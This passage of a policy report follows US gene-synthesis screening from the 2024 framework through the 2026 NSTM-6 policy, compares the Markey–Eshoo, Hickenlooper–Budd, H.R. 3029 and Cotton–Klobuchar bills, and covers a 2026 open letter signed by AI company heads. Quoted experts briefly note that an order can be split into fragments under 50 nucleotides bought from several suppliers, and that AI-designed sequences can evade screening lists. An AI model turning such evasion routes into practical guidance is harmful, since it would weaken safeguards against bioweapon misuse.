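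OSTP's 90 days ended on 3 August 2025 without a new framework. Meanwhile, the HHS preparedness office (ASPR) posted a notice in its *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that agencies would revise or replace the old one. A supplier deciding whether to pay for better screening had reason to wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned of this problem, which it called "policy whiplash", and argued that only a law would give companies enough certainty to invest. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a group of researchers from industry, universities and government, told OSTP that it strongly supported the new order's aims. EBRC (2025) had also backed the Brownley letter.

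The administration repeated its commitment in the July 2025 AI Action Plan, a list of policies meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. The plan called for requiring all institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and for enforcing this rather than relying on voluntary attestation. It also proposed a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, much as the Brownley letter had. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cites the plan as evidence that the administration considers screening a critical safeguard. The plan came closer to the bill's purchase condition than the 2024 framework had, because it referred to institutions rather than projects.

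### The 2026 policy

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (designated NSTM-6), came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It takes effect in phases over 340 days and will be fully in force in October 2027.

The purchase condition remains, but suppliers can no longer qualify just by stating that they comply. Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and anyone they pass the money on to, will have to buy from "Adherent Suppliers". HHS and the Department of Agriculture will keep the public list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains research staff. To be listed, a supplier must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more to a screener that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

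NIST has the most work to do. It will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, and test both screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by two of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity staff, counts this testing among the policy's main strengths. Reporting also becomes more direct, since verified screeners will themselves have to report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report any concerns they can't resolve.

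The rules for benchtop synthesizers are much stricter than in 2024. A machine will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized. Limited offline use will be allowed under conditions that NIST has verified. The bill left open whether a manufacturer had to check the buyer once or check every sequence. Under these rules, a laboratory with federal funding will need a machine that checks every sequence.

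Buyers who violate the policy can now lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, under which a defendant can owe three times the government's losses. The government must normally show that the false statement mattered to its decision to pay. A university that has agreed in advance that compliance with the screening policy matters to that decision will find it harder to argue otherwise later. These penalties are a far bigger threat to a large university than the civil fines in the bill, and they don't depend on the bill's faulty cross-reference.

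However, the bill had one practical advantage, because it would have let HHS charge fees to pay for enforcement. NIST's duties under the 2026 policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money for so much work in so little time. His comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. If NIST is slow to verify screeners, suppliers can't qualify, and the government will have to choose between delaying the purchase condition and cutting researchers off from their usual sources of DNA.

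Other experts 王 quoted welcomed the policy but described ways around it. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it would make misuse harder, but noted that someone could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. That takes more skill and labor than starting with long pieces, so the threshold still hinders less capable people. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the equipment rules apply only to new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old ones but doesn't require it. She also noted that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch, and that the policy applies only in the United States.

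The last limitation may matter less than it seems, because foreign suppliers that want to sell to American researchers will also have to qualify. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without an international agreement. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a company that sells nothing to federally funded American researchers lacks this incentive.

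### The private buyers

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) mainly objects that the policy still doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The start-up in the earlier example can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen, as it could under the 2024 framework, and a private laboratory can buy a benchtop machine that prints any sequence entered. The policy calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for doing this.

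Most of the market may still follow, since most large suppliers will want to qualify and many will probably then screen every customer, as Esvelt hopes. But suppliers with only private customers would remain outside, because they have little reason to bear the cost. Someone planning to misuse DNA can choose where to buy it, so even a few such suppliers would matter more than their share of sales suggests. The bill's mandate would have covered them, at least on paper.

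A future president could also revise or withdraw the policy, as Trump did with Biden's order, and could do so before suppliers have recovered the cost of complying. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which endorsed the Markey–Eshoo bill in 2023, now wants Congress to merge two newer bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that would cover every supplier regardless of who pays for the DNA.

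## What Congress did with the bill, and the bills that followed

Congress never voted on the Markey–Eshoo bill, which would have required every supplier to screen orders. Eshoo introduced the House version on 18 July 2023, and three days later it went to the health subcommittee of the Energy and Commerce Committee. Markey introduced the Senate version on 19 July, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), of which he was a member. Neither panel acted on the bill. Both versions expired when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and Eshoo left the House the same day after 32 years.

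The bill probably never had a Republican supporter. As of May 2024, U.S. Congress records listed no cosponsors in either chamber. Ishan Mehta and Hopkins describe a 2026 bill as the first bipartisan one to require private companies to screen, which implies that no Republican ever joined Markey and Eshoo. A bill sponsored only by Democrats had little chance in the Republican-controlled House. Mehta and Hopkins's list of federal actions on screening up to February 2026 doesn't include a reintroduction of the bill.

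### The guidance-only alternative

On 20 July 2023, the day after it received Markey's bill, the Senate HELP Committee approved a much milder text on gene synthesis as section 405 of S. 2333. That bill would reauthorize the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA), a law on preparing for health emergencies. The Senate draft of section 405 is nearly identical in wording to S. 2356, which Hickenlooper and Budd had introduced on 18 July.

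The bill from the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper would have required HHS to update its 2010 guidance within a year, adding recommendations on checking customers, building safeguards into synthesizers and keeping records in machine-readable formats. HHS would also have maintained a list of "sequences of concern", surveyed the industry to learn what companies and machines existed, and given technical help to any company that asked. The bill would not have required companies to screen or buyers to choose suppliers that did.

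S. 2356 was better drafted than the Markey–Eshoo bill in two respects. It expressly let HHS set the minimum length for screening, without requiring that the length permit an "unambiguous" analysis. Its list could also have included any sequence HHS thought might make an organism more harmful, even if the organism was not a select agent. That was easier to write into a bill that created only recommendations, because no company could be fined for ignoring them.

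Senator Markey's office (2023) described section 405 as "drawing from" the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, and the two texts define a gene synthesis product in nearly the same words. But section 405 left out the main points of Markey's bill, which were the screening mandate, the verification of suppliers and the purchase condition. HHS then issued new guidance in October 2023 without waiting for Congress, which soon made the first part of section 405 largely redundant.

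The Institute for Progress (IFP), which had endorsed the Markey–Eshoo bill in July, warned the leaders of the House and Senate health committees that section 405 "may do more harm than good" (*Using PAHPA to Address Biosecurity Threats*, 2023). IFP argued that a government database of harmful sequences would make it easier to find out which sequences are dangerous, while companies would remain free to print and ship them.

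The strength of this objection depends on whether HHS would have published the list. Section 405 called for a public docket where anyone could recommend sequences, but left open whether the list itself would be public. There was also a good case for an official list. Epstein and colleagues report that companies and researchers told HHS in 2020 that screening was inconsistent without one, and that an annotated database would be one of the best ways to cut the cost of screening. A list that only screeners could see might have given careful companies most of the benefit with much less risk.

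IFP asked Congress to write the screening requirements of Biden's executive order into law and extend them to the private sector. Its letter proposed making buyers responsible for ensuring that their purchases met the requirements. Unlike the Markey–Eshoo bill, this would have covered privately funded start-ups that use cheap foreign suppliers.

S. 2333 got further than Markey's bill. It reached the Senate calendar on 6 September 2023, according to LegiScan, but advanced no further and expired when the 118th Congress ended.

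### Arguments about a mandate

Most of the public debate was about mandatory screening in general rather than the Markey–Eshoo bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) calls the bill the first to propose mandatory screening, which is true only at the federal level. California's legislature had passed a mandate in 2021, and a Maryland bill from the same year would have fined uncertified providers up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council opposed that bill partly because it thought screening should be regulated federally, and the sponsors withdrew it.

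Several companies that already screen want a mandate. Emily Leproust, who runs Twist Bioscience, says most DNA companies are good actors but "there are some companies that are not good actors." Aclid also supports compulsory screening. Both would profit from a mandate, but that doesn't make them wrong about the gap in screening. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that two decades of voluntary measures have failed to produce enough screening. In a 2024 test, most of the suppliers filled orders that should have raised concern. The IGSC called that test misleading because the companies knew the orders came from people connected to well-known laboratories.

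*Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security*, a June 2024 paper by the staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, took a more cautious position. It conceded that voluntary guidance "may be an inadequate approach" and proposed baseline standards for every company that is based in the United States or ships there. It also warned that a law that couldn't adapt might be ineffective, too burdensome or even counterproductive. It recommended that the government pilot the rules with a few companies first, test compliance through exercises, and revise the standards regularly. It also recommended that the government decide which orders companies must report, because many companies had set their own thresholds so high that they reported very little. The Markey–Eshoo bill provided for none of this, although HHS could have done some of it by regulation.

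Cost was the most common practical worry. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) replies that several screening tools are free, including SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism. This answers only part of the objection, since providers must still pay staff to review flagged orders. Tools that raised fewer false alarms would help more.

Some researchers see little benefit to justify that cost. Epstein and colleagues describe the view that screening requirements are "largely performative", because institutions that take federal research money already oversee their laboratories. This is a reasonable argument against burdening universities, but a much weaker one against a mandate for suppliers, which is mainly meant to stop people outside such institutions. Others consider the risk moderate but still support screening, because they think a common standard would protect companies from liability and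 a disaster traced to synthetic DNA would badly damage the whole industry.

A mandate could also entrench the largest companies, which can more easily afford to comply, a risk Mehta and Hopkins call regulatory capture. They suggest public standards from NIST and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small providers needn't build their own systems. That seems a good answer for sequence screening, where a small company can buy much the same service as a large one, but it would work less well if the rules required extensive paperwork from every provider.

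### Standards without a mandate

The next bill left out the mandate, which avoided the argument. Representatives Yadira Caraveo, a Colorado Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, sponsored the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, H.R. 9194, in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Policy Press' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024), it had cleared the House Science Committee by mid-September, but it went no further. McCormick and Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, reintroduced it in April 2025 as H.R. 3029.

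The *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), in the version that went to the House floor, would direct NIST to research how to test screening tools, protect databases of dangerous sequences and assess whether companies comply with standards. NIST would also convene a consortium of companies, universities, nonprofits and customers, and report its findings to Congress within 18 months of the consortium's first meeting. The bill would set aside $5 million a year from 2027 through 2031, out of money that Congress would already have authorized for NIST.

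The House passed the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act on 20 July 2026 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate received it the next day and sent it to the Commerce Committee, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). It is the only one of these bills that either chamber has passed. Its appeal is clear from the House Science Committee's summary, *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, in which the committee promises to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation".

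H.R. 3029 has become more useful since the House passed it, because it would authorize money for the kind of research NIST needs to do under the 2026 policy. But Congress would still have to appropriate the $5 million, and the bill wouldn't extend screening to any additional suppliers.

### The Cotton–Klobuchar bill

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, revived the mandate on 29 January 2026 when they introduced S. 3741. Each was the third-ranking senator in their party, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026), so the bill had far more senior support than Markey's. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security endorsed both this bill and the 2023 one.

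The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would make the Commerce Department the regulator instead of HHS. Commerce would have one year to issue rules and would have to review them at least every two years.

| | Markey–Eshoo (2023) | Hickenlooper–Budd (2023) | H.R. 3029 (2025) | Cotton–Klobuchar (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead agency | HHS | HHS | NIST | Commerce |
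| Must suppliers screen? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Customer checks | Not mentioned | Recommended | Not mentioned | Required |
| Record-keeping | Not mentioned | Recommended | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Purchase condition | Any entity with federal funds | None | None | Any person with federal funds |
| Main deadline | None | 1 year, for guidance | 18 months after first meeting, for a report | 1 year, for rules |
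| Maximum penalty for a company | $500,000 per violation, or $870,549 after inflation | None | None | $750,000 |

The new bill settles the biggest legal doubt about the old one. It is separate from the select agent law, so Commerce could list any sequence of concern, including one from horsepox or from a pathogen that threatens only crops. Commerce could also quickly add newly discovered sequences provisionally. Companies would have to screen against this list, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that lists may quickly become obsolete as AI makes it easier to design sequences that evade them. The bill partly addresses this by having NIST work on models that predict what a sequence does.

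Verification is also much more specific. Commerce would audit companies and test them at random with simulated bad orders, and a company that kept failing would lose its verified status. To catch customers who split a dangerous order among several suppliers, the bill would also require companies to be able to send information about suspicious orders to a central system that compares them while protecting customers' privacy. The 2023 bill had no such system, so each company would have seen only its own part of a split order.

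To limit the burden, the bill would let companies offer faster review to universities and other institutions with good records, and would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. The exemption could save a lot of work because most orders have nothing to do with pathogens.

The new bill's coverage is narrower than the 2023 bill's in some places. A company is covered if it "synthesizes and sells" DNA to people in the United States, which seems to leave out distributors that sell DNA made by others. The 2023 bill expressly included distributors, as well as university facilities that make DNA for their own researchers. But the new bill mentions resellers of synthesizers, so it may cover some second-hand machines that the 2023 bill did not.

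The privately funded start-up would be free to buy from a foreign company that ignored the rule, as under the 2023 bill.

S. 3741 has its own drafting problems. Its enforcement clause would let the Attorney General sue over violations of the two screening requirements, but it doesn't mention the purchase condition, which is in a separate paragraph. A university that bought from a noncompliant supplier would therefore face no penalty under the bill, although a funding agency could probably still act under the terms of its grant. The enforcement clause also refers to a grace period in "subsection (a)(5)(C)", which doesn't exist. The grace period is in (a)(5)(B).

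Two omissions matter more in practice. The bill doesn't require companies to keep records or report suspicious orders to law enforcement, while the 2026 policy requires both of suppliers that want federally funded customers. It also doesn't let Commerce charge fees or give it dedicated money for its new work, whereas the 2023 bill would have let HHS charge companies.

### The open letter and the end of the 119th Congress

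On 4 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, former security officials and DNA companies in a letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Leproust, Aclid's Kevin Flyangolts, Ansa Biotechnologies' Jason Gammack and the chair of the IGSC's board signed. The text and signatures are in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organize the letter.

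The letter argues that AI makes screening more urgent but isn't the only reason for it. It notes that AI systems now outperform virologists with PhDs on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields. The signers call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" but expect the lack of expert knowledge to become less of a barrier to making biological weapons. They add that scientists and governments recognized the need for screening decades ago, so a reader can be skeptical about AI and still agree. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for his skepticism about AI hype, signed the letter.

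The AI companies' support is politically useful, but a mandate would cost them little because DNA suppliers would bear most of the expense. The suppliers' signatures are better evidence that the industry could tolerate a mandate.

The signers asked for more than S. 3741 contains. They wanted providers to record orders and sequences so that investigators could trace a threat that got past screening, including one assembled from pieces that looked harmless separately. They also encouraged states to consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines. Legislators in California and New York had already introduced bills. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, one signer argued that a patchwork of state rules would be easy to get around and called for a single federal standard with audits and penalties. S. 3741 would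 replace voluntary federal guidelines but doesn't mention state law, so companies might still have to follow several sets of rules.

A House bill followed on 31 August 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists the bill as bipartisan and gives its purpose as improving the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Eshoo's bill had stalled three years earlier.

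The merged bill that NTI proposes would also cover suppliers' sales to foreign customers, which S. 3741 leaves out. Commerce would write the rules within a year, and NIST would test the screeners, including on AI-designed sequences. The bill would keep the 2026 policy's technical system but remove its dependence on federal funding.

The letter's signatories had asked Congress to act before the session ended, but a mandate by then now looks unlikely. As of April, AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) listed one cosponsor for S. 3741 and no action since its introduction. Members of the House's biotechnology caucus have said they won't push new legislation before the end of the year, according to Legis1, and NTI is aiming for early in the next Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its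 supporters will have to reintroduce it. H.R. 3029 is the closest to passing, since it needs only the Senate's approval and the president's signature.
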